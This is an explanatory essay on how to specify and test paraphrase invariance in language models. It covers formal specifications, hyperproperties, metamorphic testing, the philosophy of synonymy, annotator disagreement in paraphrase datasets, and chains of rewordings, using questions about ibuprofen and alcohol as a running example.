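# Specifying Paraphrase Invariance for Language Models without a Formal Equivalence Relation

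## What does a paraphrase-invariance specification say?

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes text as input and produces more text. People word the same question in different ways and generally expect the same answer. A model is paraphrase invariant if it meets this expectation. A paraphrase-invariance specification defines this property precisely enough that someone could check whether a given model has it.

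Current models are not paraphrase-invariant. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering facts and mathematics. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly from one wording to another, but the models switched between right and wrong answers on many individual questions, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. This counts against the models only if the rewordings asked the same question, which is harder to establish than it seems.

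### One question or two?

Most readers would probably accept "Can I take ibuprofen with alcohol?" and "Is it safe to drink after taking ibuprofen?" as the same question. Someone asking either one seems to want to know whether ibuprofen and alcohol mix. The same sentence from the British NHS's patient advice page, *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, would answer both. It says that people taking ibuprofen can eat and drink normally but should try to avoid a lot of alcohol, because it can increase the risk of side effects.

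A pharmacist could object that the first question leaves the order open, so the person asking may have been drinking all evening and now have a headache, while the second specifies that the pill comes first. The medicines website GoodRx treats "while drinking" and "how long after" under separate headings. It advises that a single drink while taking ibuprofen is unlikely to harm most people, but that someone asking how long to wait should allow at least 10 hours after the last dose. The Drugs.com page *Can you drink alcohol with ibuprofen?* also separates the two orders. Someone who has taken regular or high doses of ibuprofen should wait at least 10 hours before drinking, and someone who has been drinking should wait at least 24 hours before taking ibuprofen. If that advice is right, a careful reply to the person with the headache would be wrong for someone who has taken the pill first.

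Expertise reduces this kind of disagreement but does not eliminate it. In *Domain-Relevant Embeddings for Medical Question Similarity* (2019), doctors reworded patients' questions while keeping the same intent, changing medical details where these would not affect the reply ("I'm a 22-y-o female" could become "My 26 year old daughter"). For each patient's question, the same doctor also wrote a related question to which the original answer would be wrong or irrelevant. Other doctors then judged the pairs, and their verdicts matched the first doctor's intention on 87.6% of 836 pairs, a figure that *Effective Transfer Learning for Identifying Similar Questions* (2020) also reports. They therefore disagreed with the first doctor on about one pair in eight, even though each pair had been written specifically to be either similar or different.

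### The formula

Written out, the specification is short:

for all x and y in D: if P(x, y), then f(x) ≈ f(y)

A paraphrase-invariance specification requires that, for all texts x and y in a range D, if x is a paraphrase of y, written P(x, y), then the model's output on x is equivalent to its output on y, written f(x) ≈ f(y). The specification has no definite meaning until a tester defines all four parts. P is the input relation, which determines which pairs of texts count as paraphrases. The model is f, which in practice includes its hidden instructions, settings and anything else that surrounds it. The sign ≈ is the rule for when two outputs count as the same. D is the range of inputs covered, which might be twenty medical questions or everything anyone could type.

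Specifications commonly take this form. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes such requirements as a precondition on the inputs, one or more calls to the model, and a postcondition on the outputs. This is useful partly because people can often state a property that any decent translator or cat-recognizer should have, even though nobody can define mathematically what a correct translation is or what it takes to recognize a cat. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, if each pixel of image x differs from the matching pixel of image c by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the model should give both images the same label. A computer can check that precondition by subtracting the pixel values.

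Albarghouthi's example for text has the same form. A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative should give the same output when someone replaces words with synonyms, as in "This movie is delightful" and "This movie is enjoyable." But here the precondition is the English phrase "replaced by synonyms," and there are no numbers to subtract. Albarghouthi agrees with those in the field who think specification is harder than verification, and text is a fairly good example of this.

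### Why a violation takes two runs

Suppose a model replies "Wait at least ten hours" to the second ibuprofen question. That reply may be good or bad advice, but it cannot by itself show that the model breaks the formula. A program that gives this reply to every input satisfies the formula, even though many of its answers would be wrong, and on this question it gives the same reply as the model. Only a second run, on a related question, can show a difference between them.

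Computer scientists call requirements of this kind hyperproperties. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) represent each execution of a system as a trace, a sequence of states. An ordinary property is a set of permitted traces, and a system has the property if all its traces belong to the set, so the traces can be checked one at a time. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. A system has it if its full set of traces is one of those sets, so whether a trace is acceptable can depend on which other traces the system produces.

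A 2-safety property is a hyperproperty whose violations can always be proved with two finite runs, though generally not with one. This makes it easier to refute than some other hyperproperties. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between one-run and two-run requirements with a bank's credit-screening model. One run can refute the requirement that "a person with no income should be denied a loan." Refuting the rule that a model which refuses someone a loan must also refuse the same person on a lower income takes two runs, one for each income. Paraphrase invariance is also a 2-safety property, at least if the model always gives the same output for the same input. Researchers have built tools that prove or refute some 2-safety properties outright for small networks that take numbers as input.

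The idea of a hyperproperty grew out of computer security. Clarkson and Schneider analyze a policy for systems that hold both secret and public data. If two runs start in states that look alike to a user without clearance, they must continue to look alike to that user. Replacing "look alike to the user" with "mean the same" gives very nearly the paraphrase formula, in which wording, like the secret data, must not affect the answer.

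But the security engineer's input relation is an equivalence relation, meaning it is reflexive (every item is related to itself), symmetric (if a is related to b, then b is related to a) and transitive (if a is related to b and b to c, then a is related to c). Any such relation puts every item in exactly one class. The engineer can define one easily by labeling each piece of data secret or public and counting two states as equivalent when their public parts are identical. Questions in English have no such labels. The pharmacist and the casual reader disagree, for example, about whether "after" in "Is it safe to drink after taking ibuprofen?" is part of the meaning or only the wording.

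### A fixed list, or every pair

How much the formula requires depends heavily on D. In the local form, the tester fixes a list of questions and requires the model to treat rewordings of each one alike. The global form covers every pair of paraphrases. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci et al., 2024) gives both forms for classifiers with numerical inputs. A model is locally robust at a point x if every x′ within a distance ε of x gets the same class as x. It is globally robust if any two points within ε of each other get the same class. The two formulas differ only in whether x is fixed in advance or ranges over all inputs, but the local one gives no guarantee about inputs more than ε from x.

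The local form is also easier to check. Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that a tester who has fixed x already knows which class its neighbors should get, so one more run, on x′, can reveal a violation. Without a fixed reference point, the tester has to find two inputs that together form a counterexample.

Tests of paraphrase invariance in language models nearly always cover only particular prompts and rewordings, and careful reports state this limit. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, includes such a test on 262 prompts. Two other language models compared each rewritten prompt with its original without seeing each other's verdicts, and the study kept a rewrite only if both accepted it. Across the four models tested, the rewording produced no statistically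 reliable shift in the behavior under study. The paper claims robustness to the rewrites it tested and expressly does not claim that arbitrary rewording has no effect. That scope is appropriate because the test covered only those prompts and the rewordings that two particular judges accepted.

### Testing without an answer key

Software testers arrived at the same kind of requirement for a practical reason. Testing a program usually requires knowing the right output for each test input, but for many programs nobody knows it, or finding it takes too much work. Testers call this the oracle problem. They get around it with metamorphic relations, which are test rules of the form "if the inputs are related in this way, the outputs must be related in that way." Christakis and colleagues give the example of a database. A tester may not know how many records a query should return, but if loosening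 the query's conditions makes it return fewer, the database has a bug.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. It defines a metamorphic relation as a relation over two or more inputs and their outputs that must hold if the program is correct. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the program on both and compares the results. Paraphrase invariance is the special case in which the transformation is rewording and the outputs have to match. This suits the ibuprofen questions because a tester who doesn't know whether ten hours is the right wait can still notice that a model replied "yes" to one wording and "no" to another. If the two wordings ask the same question, at least one reply is wrong. The test does not show which,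 and a model that gives the same wrong answer both times passes.

Whether a synonym swap is harmless depends on what the program outputs. Zheng and colleagues give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" as an example of a harmless swap. It is harmless for a program that only labels reviews positive, neutral or negative, but not for one that predicts star ratings, which could correctly give the second review an extra star.

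### When is the output the same?

So far f(x) has stood for a single output, but one prompt can lead to many different replies because language models usually choose each next word partly at random, according to probabilities they compute. Zheng and colleagues note that software and hardware details can make replies vary even when the program always takes the most probable word. Strictly, f(x) is a probability distribution over replies, and a single run is a draw from it.

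Because of this, two differing replies are not enough to refute invariance. Suppose a model replies "yes" to each ibuprofen question with probability 0.8 and "no" otherwise. Its behavior on the two wordings is identical, but if a tester runs each wording once, the replies will disagree, and the tester will report a violation, with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Running the same wording twice would produce disagreement just as often.

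There are several ways to repair the definition, and they are not interchangeable. The strictest is to require equal distributions. Clarkson and Schneider describe a probabilistic version of their security policy that does this. Everything a user without clearance might observe must be equally probable from any two starting states that look alike to that user. Applied to questions, this rule would count a difference between 0.80 and 0.79 as a violation, though that gap is too small for any practical number of runs to establish. A looser repair is to repeat the runs and compare totals. Christakis and colleagues do this for a program that plays a moon-landing game with an element of chance. The program plays ten rounds from a harder start and ten from an easier one, and must win at least as often from the easier start. Because this requirement compares twenty runs instead of two, the 2-safety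 property becomes a 20-safety property.

A specification can also compare results pooled over a whole list of questions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* does this by comparing how often a behavior occurs under the original and reworded prompts. Pooling measures whether the overall rate changes, so it can miss changes in individual answers. If rewording turns ten answers from yes to no and ten others from no to yes, the pooled rate stays the same even though twenty answers have changed. Faghih and colleagues found a similar pattern in their accuracy figures, which is a good reason to compare answers question by question where possible.

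Even after accounting for chance, we need to define ≈. For multiple-choice questions, it can mean that the chosen letter is the same. Matching strings exactly doesn't work for free text, since "Leave at least ten hours" and "Hold off until the drug has cleared your system, about ten hours" are different strings but, most people would agree, the same advice. To count them as the same answer, a tester has to judge that they express the same thing in different words. The formula therefore depends on the paraphrase relation twice, once for inputs and once for outputs.

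### What goes in the place of P

Testers have no formal definition of sameness of meaning to work from, so they use a computable substitute. One option is a paraphraser, a program (now usually a language model) that rewords a text. Testers count each rewording as related to the original. Another is an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. Testers count two texts as equivalent if the model predicts that each follows from the other. A third is a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text. Similar texts tend to get similar numbers, so testers can measure the distance between two texts and set a cutoff.

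Paraphrasing tools define little of the relation, as their instructions show. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), which turns English commands into logical formulas for controlling machines, used three language models to reword its sentences. The first strict rule in their prompt is "Do not change the meaning." This sensible instruction is circular as a definition of P, because it leaves what counts as changing the meaning up to each model.

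Suppose a model replies "Yes, a glass is usually fine" to the first ibuprofen question and "Wait at least ten hours" to the second. If a paraphraser produced the second question from the first, the test records a violation. A pharmacist who reads the first as a question about one drink, and the second as coming from someone on high doses, would see two correct replies to different questions. The formula doesn't settle which judgment is right, because it is exact only if P is, and the test includes this pair in P while the pharmacist would not.

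## Is there a fact about which wordings mean the same?

If there is a fact about which wordings mean the same, either the pharmacist or the test is wrong about the ibuprofen questions, and a good enough definition of sameness of meaning should show which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that nobody had such a definition. He argued that the obvious definitions either count too many pairs as synonymous or assume what they should explain.

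Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, arrives at the question of synonymy by examining analytic statements, which philosophers took to be true purely because of what their words mean. The usual example is "No bachelor is married." Replacing "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man" gives "No unmarried man is married," which is true by logic alone. But this explains analytic truth only if we can say what makes two expressions synonyms.

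### Quine's circle

A dictionary doesn't help, because lexicographers record synonymies already in use. Quine allows one exception for newly invented abbreviations, which are synonymous with the longer phrase by stipulation, but most English words didn't get their meanings that way.

A more promising idea, which goes back to Leibniz, is that two expressions are synonymous if swapping one for the other never changes whether a sentence is true. There are trivial counterexamples. Replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" makes "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters" false, and the replacement also fails in "bachelor of arts". Quine sets these cases aside by treating quotations and set phrases as single words. The test also doesn't have to capture poetic quality or mental associations, which no two expressions share completely.

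Whether the swap test works depends on what else the language can express. In what logicians call an extensional language, sentences only state which things have which properties, or combine such statements using words like "and," "not" and "all." Any two predicates that are true of exactly the same things pass the test in such a language. Quine's example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney," which perhaps pick out the same animals. If they do, swapping them never changes whether an extensional sentence is true. The two phrases clearly differ in meaning, so the test is too weak for an extensional language.

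Questions can also have the same correct answer without being paraphrases, as with "Does a newt have a heart?" and "Does a newt have a kidney?" A model that answers yes to the first and no to the second has made a factual error about newts, which is a different fault from being sensitive to wording.

To strengthen the test, we can add the word "necessarily" to the language. The argument then runs as follows:

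1. "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are bachelors" is true.
2. If "bachelor" and "unmarried man" pass the swap test, "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are unmarried men" is true as well.
3. "Necessarily" applies only to analytic statements, so "All and only bachelors are unmarried men" is analytic, which is just what it takes for the two expressions to be synonymous.

"Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" now fail the test, as they should, since an animal could conceivably have one organ without the other. But the argument works only if "necessarily" means something like "analytically," and synonymy was supposed to explain analytic truth. Quine writes that the reasoning is not flatly circular but has the form of "a closed curve in space."

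Quine also considers defining two statements as synonymous if the same experiences would count for or against each. He objects that experience doesn't test statements one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) illustrates this with a thermometer. A surprising reading might mean that a scientist was wrong about the temperature or that the thermometer was badly calibrated, so the reading tests the claim about temperature only in combination with assumptions about the thermometer. Quine later used an argument about translation to conclude that there is no fact of the matter about whether two expressions mean the same.

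### Doing without a definition

*In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956) argues that a term can make sense even if nobody has explained it satisfactorily. Quine seems to want a strict definition that uses no word from the same family, and few words could meet that standard. People can't define "morally wrong" without words like "blameworthy," or "true" without words like "statement" and "denial," but they don't conclude that either term is meaningless.

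People can also explain such words informally. Grice and Strawson imagine someone who claims that a neighbor's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. We wouldn't believe it, but we know that hearing the child explain the theory and answer questions about it would change our minds. If the person instead insists that the three-year-old is literally an adult, we no longer understand what they are claiming. The difference between not believing a claim and not understanding it doesn't define any of these words, but it gives a learner a way to start understanding them without already knowing one of them.

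Calling synonymy senseless would also require calling meaning senseless. If it makes sense to ask what a sentence means, then two sentences are synonymous, roughly, when every true answer to that question for one is also true for the other. Quine hesitates over whether "Everything green is extended" is analytic, and he blames the word "analytic." Grice and Strawson point out that the same hesitation arises over whether the sentence is true, because it is unclear whether a point of green light counts as extended. The pharmacist's doubt looks similar. It concerns how much "after" commits the speaker to, and one can have that doubt while fully understanding "means the same."

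Their main positive argument is that people who use "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree about where to apply them, including in new cases they were never taught. They think such agreement over an open-ended range of cases is enough to show that the words mark some distinction. They concede that a shared but mistaken theory could also produce agreement, though they think philosophers are more prone to miss distinctions than to invent them.

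This seems a good answer to the claim that "means the same" is empty, but it helps a tester less than a philosopher. A tester needs a verdict on each pair, and Grice and Strawson defend a practice of giving verdicts in which speakers hesitate over borderline cases. The philosopher David Chalmers has revived Rudolf Carnap's more procedural idea of describing many possible cases to a speaker and asking whether a word applies in each. The case of someone who has already been drinking, for example, would separate the two ibuprofen questions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the speaker must first know which cases count as possible. Pure logic doesn't rule out a married bachelor unless we already treat "bachelor" and "unmarried man" as synonyms, and if we count only the cases people can imagine, many of them would rule out curved space.

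So people's agreement about which wordings mean the same matters most in practice, but Grice and Strawson didn't measure it. Linguists and computer scientists have since asked people to judge thousands of pairs of wordings, though they first had to decide what question to ask.

### Strict and loose paraphrase

In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) distinguish a strict notion of paraphrase, which requires exactly the same meaning, from the looser notion that linguists mostly use. They call the looser kind quasi-paraphrases, which are sentences or phrases that convey approximately the same meaning in different words. For example, "The school said that their buses seat 40 students each" is a quasi-paraphrase of the same sentence with "cram in" instead of "seat," which expresses a complaint, and of a version with "might accommodate," which is less certain.

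They list 25 operations that produce quasi-paraphrases. Some barely touch the meaning, such as changing "Pat loves Chris" to "Chris is loved by Pat." Others take more liberties:

- Converse substitution turns "Google bought YouTube" into "YouTube was sold to Google."
- Approximate numerical equivalence turns "32 miles from here" into "around 30 minutes from here."
- External knowledge turns "The government declared victory in Iraq" into "Bush declared victory in Iraq."
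- Semantic implication turns "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" into "Google bought YouTube."

To see how common each operation is, Bhagat and Hovy took 30 sentence pairs from each of two paraphrase collections and classified the 355 phrase pairs in them. Every phrase pair fitted one of the 25 operations. In the collection of multiple translations, synonyms and changes of function words such as "of" and "for" made up 74% of the phrase pairs, and external knowledge made up 6%, compared with 32% in the Microsoft Research collection. Quine's problem with hearts and kidneys therefore occurs in ordinary data, since nearly a third of the matches in the Microsoft collection hold because of facts about the world and may fail when those facts change.

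Bhagat and Hovy also applied the operations to fresh sentences and asked two annotators whether the results were paraphrases. Synonym substitution succeeded 95% of the time, change of tense and semantic implication each 70%, and replacing a device with the person using it ("the plane took off" with "the pilot took off") only 30%. Each figure rests on ten sentence pairs, so small differences between them mean little. External knowledge also scored 95%, but that figure is even less informative because its pairs were drawn from ones that already counted as paraphrases.

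A loose relation of this kind would make a poor P for many tests. A model asked whether Google owns YouTube should answer differently after reading that Google bought the company than after reading that Google was in talks to buy it. A test that counted the two sentences as equivalent would record these correct answers as a violation.

The strict relation has the opposite fault, as examples from the computational linguist Graeme Hirst show. In his lecture slides *Paraphrasing Paraphrased* (2003), Hirst defines paraphrasing as talking about "the same situation in a different way." In his examples, a glass is half-empty or half-full, one speaker says "You're getting in the way" and another replies "I'm only trying to help," and news reports refer to the U.S.-led invasion, liberation or occupation of Iraq. Hirst asks what "the same situation" requires, and answers that paraphrases sometimes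 share their truth conditions, sometimes their details, and rarely their message.

Under a strict relation, "Was the invasion of Iraq justified?" and "Was the liberation of Iraq justified?" are different questions, so a model that answered no to the first and yes to the second would break no rule. Many people would still want a test to catch this, because the model seems to be taking its opinion from the questioner's vocabulary. Others would reply that the word "liberation" conveys information, and that what a model may infer from a speaker's choice of words is a separate problem. Either way, a strict relation reduces P's false alarms but causes it to miss more failures.

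The choice of what has to stay the same across paraphrases also matters. Some researchers have expected a language model to assign roughly equal probability to two paraphrases because they mean the same thing. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) disputes this, arguing that paraphrases carry different amounts of information and that theory gives no reason to expect similar probabilities.

### What the datasets count

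Dataset builders have had to choose what counts as a paraphrase, and they have chosen differently. Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, found 25 tasks that researchers treat as paraphrasing. Some, such as simplifying a text or changing its style, require exactly the same meaning, while others require only a similar one. In one example of the looser kind, a search engine suggests "why do we yawn so much" as a query related to "why do we yawn," though a doctor might well answer the two questions differently. In another, a rewritten image caption turns a "Twelfth century illustration of a man digging" into an English serf at work around 1170, which adds a nationality and a social class.

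Gohsen and colleagues then trained a program to recognize five of these tasks from pairs of texts. It sorted about 81% of held-out pairs correctly. When they ran it on four general-purpose corpora, the mixtures were very different:

| Corpus | Largest predicted type | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Research | simplification | 38.6% |
| PAWS | simplification | 62.7% |
| TaPaCo | style transfer | 76.8% |
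| Wikipedia-IPC | compression | 62.0% |

The exact shares are somewhat doubtful, since the program put only 16.3% of Wikipedia-IPC's pairs in the caption category, though the corpus consists entirely of image captions. Gohsen and colleagues acknowledge this but maintain that the corpora still differ considerably, which is plausible given how they were built. *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* (Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues, 2021) reports that TaPaCo gathers alternative translations of the same sentence into sets and treats everything in a set as equivalent, with no manual check. The labels in Quora Question Pairs, a large collection from a question-and-answer site, record whether two questions are duplicates. Its providers did not design them as paraphrase labels and warn that they contain errors.

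Mixing such corpora is therefore misleading. Suppose one model changes its answer on 5% of pairs from TaPaCo and another on 20% of pairs from Wikipedia-IPC. The second model may be less consistent, or its answers may change because the compressed captions leave out information. Pooling the two corpora into one score would only hide the problem, because the score would depend on how many pairs came from each.

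### A finer set of labels

Kanerva and colleagues at the University of Turku had annotators rate each pair of texts on a four-point scale, to record more detail than a yes-or-no label can. Label 4 means that either text can replace the other in every reasonably imaginable context. This is close to the swap test that Quine examined, but with human judgment in place of a definition. Label 3 is for texts that mean the same thing in the present context but perhaps not elsewhere. Label 2 is for related texts that aren't paraphrases, and label 1 is for unrelated texts.

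Annotators can add flags to label 4. One marks a difference in style, such as politeness or slang, and another marks a small deviation, such as "this" for "that." A third, directional flag marks pairs in which one text is more detailed, so the general version can replace the detailed one but not the reverse. If each text is more detailed in some respect, the pair gets label 3. Annotators could also reword a pair to make it a better match. "Can I return to my duties?" and "May I continue?" aren't fully interchangeable, so an annotator changed the second to "May I continue my duties?"

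Under this scheme, the pharmacist and the casual reader could at least state their disagreement precisely. The casual reader might give the ibuprofen questions a 4 with no flag, while the pharmacist might add the directional flag because only the second question specifies an order. A tester could then require compatible, rather than identical, answers to a general question and a detailed one.

Context and direction matter for most natural pairs. *Quantitative Evaluation of Alternative Translations in a Corpus of Highly Dissimilar Finnish Paraphrases* (2021) examined 34,561 naturally occurring pairs from the Turku corpus, taken from alternative subtitles for the same films and programs. It counted 24,757 as context-dependent, meaning they had label 3 or a flag for direction or small deviation. One might expect more of the pairs to be fully interchangeable, since both subtitles in a pair translate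 the same line of dialogue.

Annotators still disagreed when they used the finer labels. The Turku annotators had a 17-page manual and daily meetings, and in regular checks two or more annotators labeled the same pairs independently before the whole team settled the conflicts. Individual annotators matched the team's final label, flags included, 68.7% of the time. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was only 0.41 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Kanerva and colleagues cite 84% agreement for the Microsoft Research corpus, but its annotators had only two labels to choose from, so they had fewer ways to differ.

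### Disagreement that isn't a mistake

Some of this disagreement could be carelessness. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, collected enough judgments per pair to check. They used news interviews from NPR and CNN, in which hosts often restate what guests have said. In one, a guest mentions commentating on a papal mass for the 20th time, and the host replies, "Yes, you've been doing this for a while now." "For the 20th time" and "for a while" aren't synonyms, but here the host is clearly repeating the guest's point. Wegmann and colleagues therefore define a context-dependent paraphrase as two excerpts that are at least approximately equivalent in the given situation, though perhaps not in others.

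The annotators were recruited online and had 15 minutes of hands-on training. Of the 347 people who started, 95 gave up and 126 failed a comprehension or attention check. The rest read exchanges between a guest and a host, decided whether the host was paraphrasing any part of what the guest had said, and highlighted the relevant words. They made 5,581 judgments on 600 exchanges. In one set of 100, each exchange received 20 or 21 judgments. The others received at least three, and up to 15 if the first annotators disagreed.

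Agreement among annotators was low. On average, an annotator matched the majority of the others 65% to 72% of the time, depending on the sample. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 at chance level, ranged from 0.19 to 0.32. In one exchange, the guest says "Maybe the money will help" and the host replies "It can't hurt, let's put it that way." Nine of 20 annotators called this a paraphrase. Both judgments are reasonable, because the host could be agreeing or politely doubting that the money will help.

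Wegmann and colleagues checked a sample of 100 judgments by hand and found 90% of them at least plausible. They also reviewed the work of ten annotators and found that nine did consistently good work. During the pilot, the lead author labeled the same exchanges twice, a week apart, and didn't always reach the same verdict. The researchers judged plausibility themselves, which is a weakness because people who expect reasonable disagreement may be generous in finding it. Still, examples like the one about the money are hard to attribute to inattention. The rates shouldn't be applied to tests of reworded questions, because finding a paraphrase somewhere inside a long spoken turn is harder than comparing two short questions.

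### Degree, context and dispute

Three different troubles are mixed together in these figures, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

Sameness of meaning is sometimes a matter of degree. "Seat" is closer to "accommodate" than to "cram in," and people could agree on exactly how close each pair is without there being a yes-or-no answer to whether the two mean the same. A tester can choose a cutoff, or allow outputs to differ more as inputs do. With a cutoff, a series of small rewordings, each close enough to the one before, may end in a wording that is not close enough to the first.

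If two wordings are equivalent only in some situation c, then P needs c as a third argument, and the model must see c too. The formula becomes if P(x, y, c), then f(c, x) ≈ f(c, y). Suppose both ibuprofen questions follow the sentence "I took two tablets an hour ago and my friends have just opened some wine." The reader now knows that the tablets came before the wine, which removes most of the pharmacist's objection. If annotators judge the pair in context but the model sees each question alone, the test depends on information that the model never received.

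Adding context can also change judgments of degree. In *The Effect of Context on Metaphor Paraphrase Aptness Judgments*, Bizzoni and Lappin (2018) took 200 pairs such as "The crowd was a roaring river" and "The crowd was huge and noisy," which people had already rated from 1 to 4 as paraphrases. New raters saw each sentence with one added sentence before it and one after. Of the pairs that had averaged 4, 71.1% fell to 3, and 68.2% of those at 1 rose to 2. Only about a tenth of the pairs at 2 or 3 crossed the boundary between non-paraphrases (1 and 2) and paraphrases (3 and 4). Some drift toward the middle is normal when people re-rate extreme cases. The added sentences were also deliberately neutral, so the stability of the yes-or-no judgments doesn't show what happens when context settles an ambiguity, as in the wine example.

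People given the same context and scale can still disagree because they apply different criteria. An average score can't distinguish this disagreement from agreement that two wordings are partly similar in meaning. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a dataset in which the same four annotators rated 500 pairs of Quora questions from −5 to 5 and explained their ratings. A pair would average 0 if all four rated it 0, or if two rated it 5 and two rated it −5. In the second case, someone has to decide whose criterion to use, and no cutoff can settle that.

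The explanations help to separate disagreement from error. In another dataset that *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* covers, on whether one sentence follows from another, four annotators labeled 500 items and gave their reasons, then judged whether each label and its reason were valid. This second step can catch slips but should preserve considered differences. Some evidence suggests that such differences are systematic. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) includes profiles of individual annotators of question pairs, written by the language model Qwen3. According to one profile, the annotator scores pairs highly if they share a topic, an object and an intent, but marks down questions with added conditions or personal details, such as "I'm worried about my boards." A model's summary is weak evidence about a person, but the criterion is sensible. A doctor who needed those personal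 details might reject a pair that someone else would accept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute of this kind in a Canadian court, which had to decide whether the law could restrict marriage to heterosexual couples. The case depended partly on the meaning of "marriage." Both sides obtained sworn statements from philosophers, who disagreed about whether heterosexuality was part of the word's meaning. Neither a finer scale nor more context would have helped the court. A tester with a pair like this can either adopt one criterion and name the people who hold it, or test only the pairs that pass under every criterion. The second option leaves out many of the rewordings that people argue about.

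## What follows if sameness of meaning is a matter of degree?

A tester who sets a cutoff on sameness of meaning gets a relation like "close enough in meaning." This is a tolerance relation, which is reflexive and symmetric like an equivalence relation but need not be transitive. For example, living within a mile of each other is a tolerance relation between households, because two households can each be within a mile of a third but more than a mile from each other.

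### Six questions about ibuprofen

Here is the same thing happening with wordings:

1. How long should I wait to drink after taking ibuprofen?
2. How long should I wait between taking ibuprofen and drinking?
3. How long should I leave between ibuprofen and alcohol?
4. How long should I leave between alcohol and ibuprofen?
5. How long should I wait between drinking and taking ibuprofen?
6. How long should I wait to take ibuprofen after drinking?

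Most people would probably accept each question as a rewording of the one before. The step from 3 to 4 only swaps the nouns on either side of "and." But the first question comes from someone who has taken the pill, and the last from someone who has been drinking. According to Drugs.com, the first person should wait at least 10 hours (after regular or high doses) and the second at least 24.

A strict reader could reasonably reject the early steps, where the order of events starts to become less clear. But a cutoff that strict would also reject many rewordings that testers want to keep.

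### Why the requirement spreads

Suppose a model f gives equal outputs on every related pair, and a chain of related pairs joins x to y:

x = x₀, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ = y, with P(xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) at every step.

Then f(x₀) = f(x₁), f(x₁) = f(x₂), and so on to f(xₙ). Equality is transitive, so f(x) = f(y). The model therefore gives the same output for every input that a chain connects to x.

Being joined by a chain is itself an equivalence relation, since chains can be reversed and joined end to end. A model satisfies the specification for P exactly when it satisfies it for this larger relation. So a tester who writes a global specification with a tolerance relation ends up with an equivalence relation, probably a much coarser one than intended.

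If the answer has to be a single number of hours, no model can satisfy the specification on all six questions and also answer the first and last correctly. A model that answers those two correctly must answer at least one of the five neighboring pairs inconsistently, so its violation rate on those pairs is at least 20%. A model writing free text could meet both requirements by giving all six questions the same long reply covering both orders. That reply is good advice here, but the more questions a chain joins, the more such a reply has to cover. If chains join most questions, only a nearly constant model satisfies the global specification.

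This is normal for image classifiers, because a series of small pixel changes can turn any picture into any other. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) point out in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that local robustness can't hold at every point unless the model is degenerate. Wurm (2024) writes in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that robustness at every input "hardly ever happens," because any two regions with different labels need a strip between them where both labels are allowed. Text could be different, because there may be no chain of acceptable rewordings from a text about ibuprofen to one about the French Revolution.

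### How far do chains reach?

Quora Question Pairs contains some real chains. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, linked every two questions that the dataset labels as duplicates and assumed that duplication is transitive. They found 90 pairs labeled "not duplicate" even though a chain of duplicates joined them, treated these labels as mistakes and reversed them all. Some clearly were mistakes, such as the label on a pair asking about the "color" and the "colour" of the sun. But the 90 also include "When do people usually get married?" paired with "Why do people get married?", and a question about whether hamsters can eat carrots paired with one about honey. In those cases the original label looks right, so duplication does not seem to be transitive.

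These ninety conflicts are a tiny share of the roughly 255,000 non-duplicate labels, but they undercount the bad chains, because a conflict shows up only if someone labeled the two ends of a chain as a pair. Assuming transitivity also produced more than 114,000 new duplicate pairs that nobody had labeled. On a test set extended in the same way, a model trained on the extended and corrected data scored 94.2%, compared with 89.7% for one trained on the original data. On the original test set, the scores were 91.0% and 90.4%. The larger gain is poor evidence for transitivity, since the extra test labels depend on it. However, the questions fell into many separate clusters, so the links that people labeled don't chain most of this collection together.

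Researchers have also built chains by having a language model reword a text, then reword the result, and so on. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) did this for 100 rounds with 30 news texts of 100 to 200 words, telling the models to preserve the full meaning. They split each output into small factual claims and had another model check them against the original. Factual accuracy fell steadily and hadn't clearly leveled off by round 100. Chains that mixed three models lost the most accuracy.

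Their most striking example comes from a companion experiment that repeatedly translated texts into Thai and back. In the original text, a lorry driver is fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car. After ten rounds, a bus is fined instead, and after 100, a small car receives $50,000 in compensation following a collision with a rock and an explosion.

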